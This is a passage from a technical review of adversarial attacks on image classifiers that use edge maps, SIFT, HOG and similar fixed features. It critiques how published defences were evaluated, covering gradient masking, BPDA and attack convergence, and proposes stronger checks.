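Masking can also occur without any preprocessor. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined ballot classifiers that were often so confident that their outputs rounded to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the usual loss depends on the difference between the output and the correct label, so it became zero. On one network, the attack's success also didn't rise steadily with the budget, which is one of the signs above. A modified loss overcame the problem. An edge-based classifier can have the same problem, and then a good stand-in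 for Canny won't be enough.

### Evaluation standards and automated tools

The absence of warning signs doesn't establish that an evaluation is sound. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019 but caution that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Several items apply directly to edge maps and SIFT:

- Attack the complete system, with a loss suited to the defence.
- Plot accuracy against the budget until the attack succeeds on every image.
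- Double the number of steps to confirm that this finds no further adversarial examples.
- Include at least one score-based and one decision-based attack.
- Use the same attack code on a similar system without the defence, and confirm that it succeeds there.
- Count an image as robust only if every attack on it failed.

A year later, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the designers had tested adaptive attacks, yet stronger attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence. Designers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with a simple gradient attack on the whole system, adding complexity only if it fails, and checking that a higher loss means the attack is closer to success.

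Tramèr and colleagues describe an alternative attack objective that suits hand-crafted features well. The attacker picks an image from another class and changes the original until the classifier's internal features for the two images match. Against HOG or SIFT, the attacker could try to match the other image's descriptors instead of just causing a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attacks used in training were too weak.

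They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but automated tools are still useful as a minimum standard. AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's creators tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. On a system with a thresholded edge map, however, the three gradient-based attacks would make no progress unless the tester first added a BPDA stand-in. Without one, Square Attack is the only meaningful test in the set.

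*Keep It Real* (2025) runs a more tailored evaluation, attacking image compressors used as preprocessors with the compressor's own gradient, BPDA with the identity function, and BPDA with a learned stand-in. One compressor, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradient, but its accuracy collapsed under both forms of BPDA. Compressors designed to produce realistic pictures lost only a little accuracy. For one of them, the true gradient gave the strongest attack or nearly so, which suggests that its robustness wasn't simply gradient masking. At the large budget of 16/255, the learned stand-in sometimes beat the true gradient, so BPDA is worth trying even on a differentiable preprocessor.

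### Preprocessors designed to defeat BPDA

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* that a preprocessor can defeat both BPDA and EOT if it preserves the classifier's predictions, changes the image substantially, acts randomly and is non-differentiable. Their best design first compresses the image in a way similar to JPEG, then randomly stretches and squeezes parts of it, which moves some pixels and drops others.

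The test used 100 ImageNet pictures and targeted attacks, which succeed only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label. The attacks could change pixel values by a root-mean-square of at most 0.05. BPDA combined with EOT produced the target label on 7% of the pictures, but accuracy fell from 95% to 58%. The classifier therefore mislabeled 42% of the pictures under attack, and these are adversarial examples in the ordinary sense.

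Qiu and colleagues then found a better attack. It ignored the compression, used EOT on the random distortion, and tried the resulting pictures on the full system until one worked. After 10,000 rounds, which took about 20 hours, it had succeeded on 90% of the pictures and accuracy was 8%. They consider this too much computation to be practical and show that repeated compression slows the attack down. It needed 59 rounds to reach 50% success with one compression pass and 538 with two, and did not reach it in 10,000 rounds with three. But these numbers only measure how many rounds one rather inefficient search needs, so they don't show that extra compression leaves fewer adversarial examples to find.

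The argument for changing the image substantially is also incomplete, because only the identity version of BPDA requires g(x) ≈ x. In general, the stand-in only has to resemble g, but Qiu and colleagues describe no stand-in other than the identity. A Canny edge map is non-differentiable and looks nothing like the photograph, yet Sun and colleagues attacked it successfully using a smooth version. An attacker could treat the design by Qiu and colleagues similarly, running both stages exactly on the forward pass, then differentiating through the distortion and using a learned stand-in for the compression on the backward pass. To establish robustness, the design would have to withstand that attack, as well as untargeted attacks and decision-based attacks run until they converge.

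### What a failed attack proves

If the real system mislabels an image changed within the budget, it is not robust on that image, even if the attack used a crude gradient to find the change. A failed attack shows only that one search, with its particular stand-in, loss and number of steps, found no such change. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that none exists.

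A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the same attack defeats a comparable system and when quite different attacks also fail. Random trials add little on their own. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million of them would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails on one trial in a billion. A guaranteed lower limit on robust accuracy requires a proof that covers every allowed change, like the one Chen and colleagues obtained for rounded digits. This guarantee holds only for the images examined, not for new ones.

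## Do classifiers that use edge maps resist attacks designed for them?

Most edge-based defences build on a finding by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, that convolutional networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues also made a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by transferring other styles onto photographs, which removes the original texture and pushes a network to learn shape. According to Borji, a network trained on these images did better than an ordinary one on both clean and distorted images. But distortions such as blur aren't designed to defeat a particular network, so this result doesn't show whether relying on shape also helps against adversarial examples.

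### Shape bias without an edge detector

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, made a network rely more on shape without putting an edge detector in front of it, so nothing blocked the attacker's gradient. They trained this network, which takes ordinary photographs, partly to imitate the answers of a teacher network that had learned to classify recordings from an event camera. An event camera registers only changes in brightness, so it picks up outlines well. On pictures whose shape and texture conflict, the trained network had a shape bias of 0.375, compared with 0.212 for an ordinary network (a network that always follows shape scores 1).

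The student was more accurate than the ordinary network under FGSM and PGD at budgets up to 1/255, the largest Kihara and colleagues tried. But across five architectures, two attacks and three budgets, imitating the event-camera teacher raised accuracy in 19 of 30 combinations and lowered it in 11, once by 20.7 percentage points. Most of the drops were in the two largest networks. When they used a stronger training recipe for both the student and the ordinary network, the student was still better on shape but no longer more accurate under attack.

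The comparison also included networks trained in other ways. One student network learned from a teacher trained on the differences between two altered copies of the same greyscale image, a simple imitation of event-camera data. The table shows each network's accuracy on sketches, which contain little texture, and the area under the curve that plots accuracy under PGD attack against the attack budget. A larger area means more robustness.

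| Training | Accuracy on sketches | Area under PGD curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 6.2 |
| Event-camera teacher | 28.1% | 8.9 |
| Imitation event data | 20.5% | 10.2 |
| Adversarial training | 21.3% | 24.1 |

The two most robust networks were the worst at recognising sketches. Relying on shape and resisting attacks therefore seem to be largely separate properties.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Shift from Texture-bias to Shape-bias* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network trained on generated pictures with deformed edges outperformed earlier methods under various kinds of perturbation noise. Like the event-camera experiment, this training changes what the network learns, but an attacker can still directly alter the pixels the network receives. An edge detector prevents this if the classifier receives only the detector's output.

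### Classifying the edge map alone

Sun and colleagues tested this design with EdgeNetRob. They trained the classifier without adversarial examples, so any robustness had to come from the edges. The results below come from their BPDA attack on the complete system.

They first compared three edge detectors, including RCF, a neural network that learns to find edges, and Robust Canny, their modified version of Canny. The comparison used Fashion MNIST and an attack budget of 25/255.

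| Accuracy on | RCF | Canny | Robust Canny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 90.15% | 88.32% | 87.00% |
| FGSM | 50.07% | 66.98% | 79.03% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 3.37% | 54.07% | 78.53% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.18% | 39.99% | 76.75% |

The learned edge detector gave no protection, as expected from Cosgrove and Yuille's attacks on a similar network. It would have looked moderately robust if tested only with FGSM.

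Robust Canny adds one step to the usual five in Canny edge detection. After computing the strength of the image gradient, it sets every value below a level α to zero before thinning the edges. Sun and colleagues call this step noise masking and credit it with the rise from 39.99% to 76.75%.

However, in the version of Canny described earlier, masking has the same effect as raising any threshold below α to α. Thinning keeps a pixel if it is stronger than its two neighbours across the edge, and a neighbour below α is weaker than a pixel above α whether or not masking sets it to zero. Masking removes pixels below α, as the higher thresholds would. (Programs that interpolate between neighbouring pixels may give slightly different results.) The improvement therefore has to come from stricter settings or from an attack that works poorly against the extra step. To rule out the second explanation,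 a tester could attack the equivalent ordinary Canny, which has one fewer threshold to approximate.

Stricter settings could plausibly explain much of the gain on this dataset. With a budget of 25/255, an attacker can change a Sobel response by up to about 0.78, but the outline of a white shirt on a black background has a response close to 4. A high threshold can therefore remove most of what the attacker adds and still keep the outline. Masking lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary Canny. Discarding the original pixels lowered it more, since an ordinary network scored 92.88% on clean images.

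### Comparison with adversarial training

Sun and colleagues then compared their two systems with adversarial training on five datasets. The budget was 8/255 for CelebA, a set of celebrity face photos, and 4/255 for Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet itself, they compared against a faster form of adversarial training and did not test EdgeGANRob. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy after 40 PGD steps.

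| Dataset | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | EdgeNetRob | EdgeGANRob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 92.88 / 0.48 | 86.99 / 72.62 | 87.00 / 76.75 | 87.14 / 72.69 |
| CelebA | 98.30 / 0.00 | 92.75 / 81.31 | 94.51 / 82.81 | 95.88 / 84.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.89 / 0.00 | 76.50 / 44.15 | 79.21 / 33.08 | 76.25 / 37.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.55 / 0.00 | 48.10 / 22.31 | 48.20 / 19.53 | 44.30 / 13.55 |
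| ImageNet | 76.40 / 0.00 | 55.45 / 30.20 | 64.13 / 22.73 | not tested |

On Fashion MNIST and CelebA, a fixed edge detector with ordinary training did at least as well as adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. This is the best result for hand-crafted edges in the papers covered here, and the attack took the detector into account. Refilling the colours and textures helped on CelebA, where EdgeGANRob had the highest accuracy of the three defended systems on both clean and attacked images.

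On the three datasets of more varied photographs, the edge systems lost to adversarial training under attack, although EdgeNetRob had better clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues describe the edges in these pictures as less clear or more complicated. Robust Canny alone dropped too much detail, so for these datasets they combined its output with edge features from a small three-layer neural network. They measured each part separately on CIFAR-10:

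| Edges given to the classifier | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Canny | 67.85% | 36.31% |
| Learned edges | 87.11% | 0.82% |
| Both | 79.21% | 33.08% |

With hand-crafted edges, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was therefore 36.31%, and clean accuracy fell by 24 percentage points. Learned edges recovered about half of that loss, but they were easier to attack and lowered robust accuracy by three points.

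Robustness to attacks also did not guarantee robustness to ordinary corruption such as fog, blur and noise. On corrupted pictures, EdgeNetRob scored higher than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 (71.73% against 67.15%) but lower on Tiny ImageNet (22.60% against 27.43%).

### Had the attack finished?

The drop in accuracy between 10 and 40 attack steps is a reason to doubt some of these results. On CIFAR-10, EdgeNetRob's accuracy fell from 45.26% after 10 steps to 33.08% after 40, while the adversarially trained network's fell only from 45.80% to 44.15%. A test that stopped at 10 steps would have made the two defences look about equally good. The next table gives this drop in percentage points for every dataset.

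| Dataset | Adversarial training | EdgeNetRob | EdgeGANRob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| CelebA | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.3 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.3 | 8.5 | not tested |

An attack that has converged gains little from extra steps. PGD had nearly converged after 10 steps against adversarial training. But against the edge systems on photographs, it still found many new adversarial examples between steps 10 and 40, and would probably have found more with a few hundred steps. BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with an exact gradient, so we would expect this pattern if the test stopped too early. The CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet figures for the edge systems are best read as upper limits that a longer attack would lower. The same applies to ordinary Canny on Fashion MNIST, where accuracy fell 14 points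 between 10 and 40 steps.

EdgeNetRob's accuracy on Fashion MNIST and CelebA drops only slightly under attacks designed for it. This may be because few adversarial examples remain, or because the attack relies on an approximation of the edge detector whose gradients don't help find them. Real robustness is plausible because the images have clear outlines, but the published accuracies aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

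Sun and colleagues found that the edge systems did better than adversarially trained networks in SPSA tests, and concluded that their BPDA attack was strong enough. But SPSA can fail for other reasons, so its failure is weak evidence that the BPDA attack had converged. Running the BPDA attack until accuracy stops falling and testing the complete system with a decision-based attack would be more informative.

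Borji used a classifier trained on Canny edge maps as a baseline, which comes close to an independent test of the edge-only design. On MNIST digits, its accuracy stayed at 96% on edge maps of images attacked by PGD with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 49.0% on clean edge maps to 25.9% on edge maps of attacked images. It was almost the same, 25.3%, at a budget four times as large, so something other than the perturbation, such as a difference in how the program computed the edge maps, may explain part of the drop. The attack did not take the Canny step into account, so the MNIST result doesn't establish robustness to an attacker who targets the edges.

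Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise*, trained classifiers on Canny edge maps of brain scans and chest X-rays. The only attack they tested was FGSM, with a budget of 0.015, or about 4/255. On the brain scans, the accuracy of a small network trained on the original pictures fell from 97% to 56%, while the same design trained on edge maps fell from 95% to 86%. With other networks, the benefit ranged from large to none. ResNet50 scored 67% under attack with the original pictures and 66% with edges. InceptionV3 did better with edges than without, but its accuracy with edges still fell from 89% to 29%.

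These tests appear to have added the noise to the edge map after Canny had run. Each pixel of a Canny map is either 0 or 1, so a shift of 0.015 produces a map that the detector could never output, and rounding would remove the shift. A real attacker changes the photograph, which can turn edge pixels on or off, a change of 1 at each pixel. The results therefore don't measure how well the complete system resists an attack. Kansana and colleagues also ran Canny on attacked photographs and found the noise much more visible in the edge maps than in the photographs, which counts against their premise that edges stay relatively stable.

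### A binary edge branch beside the pixels

Other classifiers use edges in addition to pixels. *Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a binary edge feature branch that runs beside an ordinary network. The branch applies two or three layers of Sobel-like filters. The researchers fix which weights are positive, negative or zero, and training adjusts their magnitudes. A threshold then turns each response into 1 if it reaches a set fraction of the strongest response in its channel, and 0 otherwise. The classifier receives these binary features together with the network's usual ones.

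The main tests used no adversarial training, so the gain came from the branch. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the gain was much larger under one-step FGSM than under eight-step PGD.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 83.70% | 28.59% | 1.93% |
| VGG16 with edge branch | 82.95% | 45.60% | 8.05% |
| ResNet34 | 79.19% | 7.82% | 0.47% |
| ResNet34 with edge branch | 74.58% | 14.88% | 1.01% |

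The branch's edge filters seem to matter more than its threshold. Removing the filters lowered VGG16's accuracy under PGD from 8.05% to 2.90%, while removing the threshold lowered it to 6.73%.

Even these small gains may be overstated, because the attack's gradient did not pass through the threshold. Ding and colleagues tried three gradients for the threshold step under FGSM. On VGG16, accuracy was 44.40% with a zero gradient, 44.93% with the slope of a sigmoid, and 64.24% with the straight-through estimator, which treats the threshold as if it returned its input unchanged. They chose zero for the remaining tests, so the attack used only the gradient through the pixel input, not the edge branch.

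That choice was reasonable among the three options, but the comparison was narrow. It used a single-step attack, while a good stand-in can guide an attack over many steps. The sigmoid had one fixed width. As printed, its formula decreases as the edge response increases, so unless this is a misprint, its gradient had the wrong sign. A stand-in with a fixed threshold also leaves out another way to attack the branch. The threshold depends on the strongest response in the channel, so an attacker who raises that response can switch off weaker edges all over the picture.

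An attacker may be able to fool a classifier that uses edge features without changing those features. In several CIFAR-10 pictures that Ding and colleagues examined, FGSM at 16/255 left the binary edge features exactly the same, as the designers had hoped, but the ResNet34 system still followed the altered texture and changed its answer. Ding and colleagues call the method "effective but not that significant" and suspect that simply joining the two sets of features limits its benefit. They also report that the edge branch improved networks with adversarial training. *Learnable edge detectors can make deep convolutional neural networks more robust* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, includes a black-box attack and again reports higher accuracy than the original networks.

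### Shape Defense

Borji's Shape Defense adds a Canny edge map to the image as a fourth channel and uses adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it appears to do far better than the binary branch. Under 40-step PGD at 8/255, it scored 66.1%, compared with 45.0% for an adversarially trained network that used only pixels. At 32/255, where the attacker can change each pixel by up to an eighth of its full range in either direction, the scores were 39.2% and 5.6%.

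Borji's algorithm, the attack behind these figures, treats the edge map as a fourth input channel that the attacker can alter directly. It computes changes to all four channels, then discards the altered edge map and runs the edge detector on the altered picture to make a new one. It therefore computes the pixel changes without accounting for their effect on the edges.

Borji also reports that accuracy was 15.5% at 8/255 and 0.6% at 32/255 before the program recomputed the edges. These figures show how heavily the network depends on the edge channel, but they are not robust accuracies, because a real attacker cannot alter that channel directly. Borji compares the edge map to a checksum and suggests that the network learns to rely on the recomputed edges when the pixels are misleading. If so, an adaptive attack should target the edges.

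The MNIST results show a warning sign of gradient masking. With a perturbation limit of 64/255, the full system was 93.9% accurate under 40-step PGD and 92.2% accurate under one-step FGSM. Borji attributes this to stronger attacks disturbing the picture less, which leaves the edges more intact. That would make sense for an attack that ignores edges, but an iterative attack on the complete system should do at least as well as a single step.

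Borji ran two tests described as adaptive, but both were transfer attacks. One used the trained substitute for Canny on MNIST. The other attacked a classifier that used HED, the learned edge detector, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. This second attack completely fooled the HED-based classifier, but a classifier with real Canny edges remained largely accurate on the same pictures. The two detectors produce quite different edge maps, so poor transfer is unsurprising. Neither attack ran Canny forwards at each step and used the substitute only for the gradient.

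A separate experiment better shows how much the edges add. On CIFAR-10, Borji combined them with two published forms of adversarial training designed to need less computation, and tested each with 10-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Training method | Pixels alone, clean / attacked | With recomputed edges, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 76.7% / 38.1% | 86.6% / 41.6% |
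| Free adversarial training | 77.4% / 44.9% | 77.7% / 45.2% |

Adding edge maps raised accuracy under attack by 3.5 percentage points with one method and 0.3 with the other, compared with 21 in Borji's own training procedure. With fast adversarial training, edge maps raised clean accuracy by almost ten points, which is more than either method gained under attack and doesn't depend on the quality of the attack.

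Borji's other design uses an image generator to turn the edge map back into a picture, much like EdgeGANRob, and needs no adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, it matched the original classifier on clean images and did much better on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, the generated pictures were poor, and the design was less accurate than the original classifier on clean images. Borji argues that an attacker would also have to fool the generator, and that the generated picture would show this. But Sun and colleagues attacked a similar system through its generator, and nobody looks at the generated pictures when a classifier runs automatically.

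### EdgeNet and the value of a control

*Harnessing Edge Information for Improved Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Li, Du and Xu, 2024) adds edges to a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. A side branch, EdgeNet, processes a Canny edge map and adds its output to the main network's intermediate layers. Training adjusts only the branch and the final classification layer. The branch's output starts at zero, so at first it doesn't disturb what the main network has already learned.

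Li and colleagues trained EdgeNet on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, which is a form of adversarial training. They tested it on ImageNet with five PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, a quarter of the budget Sun and colleagues used on that dataset. Li and colleagues do not explain how the attack's gradient passed through Canny.

They also ran a control that most other studies lack, in which they kept the same branch and training but gave the branch the original picture instead of the edge map.

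| System | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, final layer retrained | 80.2% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| With branch, picture as input | 82.7% | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| With branch, edge map as input | 83.7% | 69.8% | 48.8% |

The full system gained 33.3 percentage points under PGD, but 31.5 of these came from the branch and its training, without any edges. Replacing the picture with the edge map added 1.8 points under PGD and 5.4 under FGSM. Even this comparison may favour the edges, because the attacker has an exact gradient through the branch when it receives the picture, but needs the tester to supply a differentiable stand-in for the Canny step when it receives the edge map. If Li and colleagues did not supply one, the edge version faced a weaker attack, and the true contribution of the edges could be smaller than 1.8 points or even negative.

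## Does adding SIFT or other fixed features to a neural network make it more robust?

SIFT-Graph, which gives a classifier SIFT features as well as pixels, was much more accurate under attack than the same network without SIFT, but only when perturbations were limited to far less than the usual 8/255. These results come from a short November 2025 workshop paper by He and colleagues, who call them preliminary.

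### SIFT-Graph's results

The system describes each keypoint with 133 numbers: 128 for the SIFT descriptor, two for position, and one each for orientation, size and strength of response. A graph attention network learns how much to weight each keypoint's neighbours, passes this information along the links, and then pools it into one summary of the picture.

The image network beside it is either ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, or ResNet-50, a convolutional network. He and colleagues took trained versions of both, added the SIFT branch to each, and briefly trained the combined systems without adversarial training. They then ran PGD attacks at nine perturbation budgets. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10.

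| Budget | In steps of 1/255 | Transformer | Transformer with SIFT | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.88% | 96.79% | 94.65% | 95.87% |
| 0.0010 | 0.3 | 48.40% | 60.64% | 17.06% | 40.19% |
| 0.0032 | 0.8 | 15.60% | 51.39% | 6.55% | 19.97% |
| 0.0056 | 1.4 | 4.10% | 41.06% | 1.25% | 9.79% |
| 0.0100 | 2.6 | 0.80% | 24.58% | 0.70% | 3.71% |
| 0.0316 | 8.1 | 0.00% | 2.78% | 0.23% | 0.68% |

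At a budget of 0.0056, SIFT raised the transformer's accuracy tenfold, but at 0.0316, very close to 8/255, the system with SIFT labelled only 2.78% of the images correctly. The adversarially trained network that Sun and colleagues compared with their edge systems was 44% accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The gains were smaller on the other two datasets. At a budget of 0.0056, SIFT raised the transformer's accuracy from 9.2% to 15.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 8.2% to 14.2% on Tiny ImageNet. It also lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 and 4.2 percentage points, respectively. On CIFAR-100, the plain transformer did better than the one with SIFT at the two smallest budgets (34.7% against 29.3% at 0.0010), although He and colleagues describe the transformer's improvement as consistent across all datasets and budgets.

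### Real robustness or a missing gradient?

He and colleagues call their attack white-box but do not explain how the gradient passed through SIFT or how many steps PGD took. They also report no BPDA or gradient-free attacks, and the paper does not link to code where readers could check these details.

A gap in the gradient would not have shown up during training. SIFT has no learned parameters, so training the graph network requires gradients only back to the SIFT features, whereas an attack needs them back to the pixels.

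The results could mean that SIFT provides real robustness at small budgets, which is plausible for keypoint detection. An attacker with a budget of 1.4/255 can change a keypoint's response by only about 0.002, compared with Lowe's contrast threshold of 0.03, so most keypoints would pass or fail the contrast test as before. But the descriptors can change a little, and the graph network that takes them as input is an ordinary neural network with no adversarial training.

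The other explanation is that PGD followed only the gradient through the pixels, which would inflate robust accuracy because the attack leaves out the SIFT branch. That branch could then keep the label correct while the pixel branch is only slightly wrong, but a larger budget would let the attacker push the pixel branch far enough to outweigh it. Under both explanations, accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows, as it did.

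At the two smallest budgets, the perturbation may not have changed the SIFT features. OpenCV's SIFT accepts only 8-bit images, and budgets of 0.0010 and 0.0018 are less than half of one 8-bit step, so rounding would restore the original picture. The transformer system's accuracy still fell from 96.79% to 60.64%. If He and colleagues used a SIFT program with this limit and rounded the pixels, the SIFT features were unchanged and the perturbed pixels alone were enough to cause those errors.

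Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to SIFT, because the combined system had extra training and new final layers that the plain networks lacked. SIFT-Graph has no control for this. The EdgeNet experiment had one, and it showed that the extra branch and training accounted for nearly all of the gain.

### How to tell the two apart

A tester with the trained model could separate these explanations with four checks:

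1. Hold the image network's output constant and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Whatever remains has come through SIFT. If nothing remains, the attack was missing a branch.
2. Repeat PGD with BPDA, using a differentiable descriptor such as Kornia's as the stand-in at the keypoints that the real SIFT found. Add steps until accuracy stops falling.
3. Run Square Attack, which needs no gradient from either branch.
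4. Train another copy in the same way, but give its graph network keypoints from unrelated pictures. This measures how much of the gain comes from the extra training.

If the transformer system still labelled about 41% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 0.0056 after the second and third checks, and the copy in the fourth did much worse, SIFT would be making the system more robust at that budget. If accuracy fell to around 4%, the missing gradient would explain nearly all of the improvement. The BPDA attack would still miss changes that create or delete keypoints, so a thorough tester would also try the patches from the forensic attacks, scaled down to fit the budget.

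Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show how much the choice of attack can matter. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, very gently, for at most one pass through the data. Every operation was differentiable. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 classifier and a budget of 8/255, the same system gave these results:

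| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and five restarts | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | 75% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from the loss | 5% |
| Square Attack | 1% |
| BPDA | 0% |

The denoiser barely changed the picture, so the BPDA attack could treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. Boytsov and colleagues conclude that the denoiser was masking the gradient, even though it had none of the components that usually cause this. So even if a SIFT branch were fully differentiable, a PGD test alone would not be enough to show robustness.

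Their experiments also give a reason to run BPDA as well as Square Attack. When they built three such systems and chose one at random for each prediction, accuracy was 74% under Square Attack but 3% under BPDA.

### HOG and SIFT as a second opinion

Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2023), in *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks*, used HOG and SIFT to settle disagreements between neural networks. Their system identifies 200 species of bird. One network looks at the whole picture, and others look at parts such as the beak, wing and tail. If the whole and the parts give the same species, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it crops out the parts and computes HOG and SIFT features from them. Random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, use these features to make a third prediction. The system chooses the species that two of the three predictions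 agree on, and if all three differ, it adds up their scores.

Siddique and colleagues attacked the test images with FGSM and an iterative version of it. The table compares their system with two ordinary networks. Perturbation budgets are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Attack | ResNet | VGG | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.35% | 50.18% | 76.40% |
| FGSM, budget 50 | 15.08% | 15.83% | 41.28% |
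| FGSM, budget 150 | 2.61% | 0.99% | 4.43% |
| Iterative, budget 18 | 13.06% | 42.03% | 61.17% |
| Iterative, budget 50 | 5.03% | 31.08% | 54.25% |

The full system was the most accurate under every attack, but Siddique and colleagues created the attacked pictures with a ResNet50, so the full system faced only transfer attacks that didn't take its random forests or voting into account. VGG also held up well against the iterative attacks, without any HOG or SIFT features. At a budget of 18, it kept 84% of its clean accuracy, while the full system kept 80%. The full system kept a larger share than VGG under the other three attacks.

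The reported settings of the iterative attacks are also doubtful. Siddique and colleagues give a step size of 1 and ten iterations for both, so no pixel could change by more than 10, and budgets of 18 and 50 should have produced the same images. But ResNet's accuracy differed by eight points, so the actual settings must have been different from those reported.

These accuracies also don't show how much HOG and SIFT contributed. The full system also learned from labels that mark where each part of the bird is, which may explain much of its lead on unaltered pictures. Hsain and colleagues found that transferred attacks lower the accuracy of HOG classifiers, so an attack on all the components together would probably do more damage.

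Medical researchers have tried similar combinations. In *FRNet*, Neha, Chaturvedi and Shafique (2024) found that FGSM and PGD attacks work on images of malaria cells, and proposed a defence that uses HOG, SIFT and two other hand-crafted features. Hsain and colleagues described a system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that combined HOG and other fixed features with a deep network and scored 99.9% on adversarial examples. The system also used adversarial training, and they did not measure HOG's contribution separately.

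### Network layers modelled on SIFT

A designer can also borrow SIFT's ideas without its yes-or-no decisions, which gives an attacker a gradient to follow. Sun, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Extreme Value Preserving Networks*, built a network called EVPNet from three such components:

- **Difference filters** imitate SIFT's difference images. The network applies the same learned filter twice in a row and subtracts each result from the next.
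- **A truncated activation** plays the part of SIFT's contrast test. It turns a response x into |x| − θ if |x| is at least θ, and into zero otherwise. The network learns the threshold θ.
- **A normalisation layer** measures the overall strength of each feature across the picture and rescales the results, much as SIFT rescales its descriptors.

EVPNet has no keypoints, so an attacker does not have to deal with keypoints that suddenly appear and disappear. The next table shows results for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and an attack budget of 8/255.

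| Attack | Original network | EVPNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.68% | 92.85% |
| FGSM | 24.23% | 66.21% |
| PGD, 10 steps of 1/255 | 3.03% | 41.06% |
| PGD, 10 steps of 2/255 | 0.00% | 12.19% |
| PGD, 40 steps of 2/255 | 0.00% | 6.84% |

Doubling the step size removed most of the apparent robustness, and running the attack for longer removed almost half of what was left. The accuracy of a 56-layer version fell from 29.39% after 10 steps to 7.43% after 40. Sun, Li and Zhang consider it remarkable that a network with no adversarial training keeps any accuracy under this attack. Since accuracy was still falling, a longer attack might leave even less.

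The difference filters and truncated activation, the components closest to SIFT's extreme values, did little without the normalisation layer. Under ten attack steps of 2/255, accuracy was 0.01% with those two components, 1.66% with the normalisation layer alone, and 12.19% with all three.

With adversarial training, EVPNet's advantage under a 40-step attack was 2.1 percentage points for the smaller network and 0.9 for the larger one. The larger network also gained 3.3 points in accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, a 50-layer EVPNet with ordinary training had 8.30% accuracy under a ten-step attack, against 1.20% for a comparable network.

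Sun, Li and Zhang also report that EVPNet did better on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than on CIFAR-10, and suggest that it suits objects defined by their shape. But on SVHN, networks trained on PGD examples did much worse under PGD than ordinarily trained networks. Training on PGD examples usually helps against PGD, so the attack may not have worked properly on this dataset.

### Gabor filters and wavelets at the front of a network

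Dapello and colleagues introduced VOneNet in 2020. It replaces the first layer of a convolutional network with a model of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The model consists mainly of Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that fade out towards their borders. Each filter responds to edges or stripes of a particular width and direction. The designers chose the filters' fixed weights to match recordings from macaque monkeys. The layer then adds random noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in real neurons.

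Dapello and colleagues reported robustness comparable to adversarial training. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) attributes this result to a weak attack that used a sixteenth of the usual budget. Su and Kempe retested the layer on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, placing it in front of a small convolutional network and attacking with 20 steps of PGD. They averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step to deal with the noise.

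They also replaced the Gabor filters with wavelet scattering, a fixed transformation that filters the picture at several scales and in several directions. It takes the absolute value of each response and averages it over a small area, then repeats the process on the responses.

| First layer | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters, no noise | 64.42% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
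| Gabor filters, neuron-like noise | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| Wavelet scattering, no noise | 76.44% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
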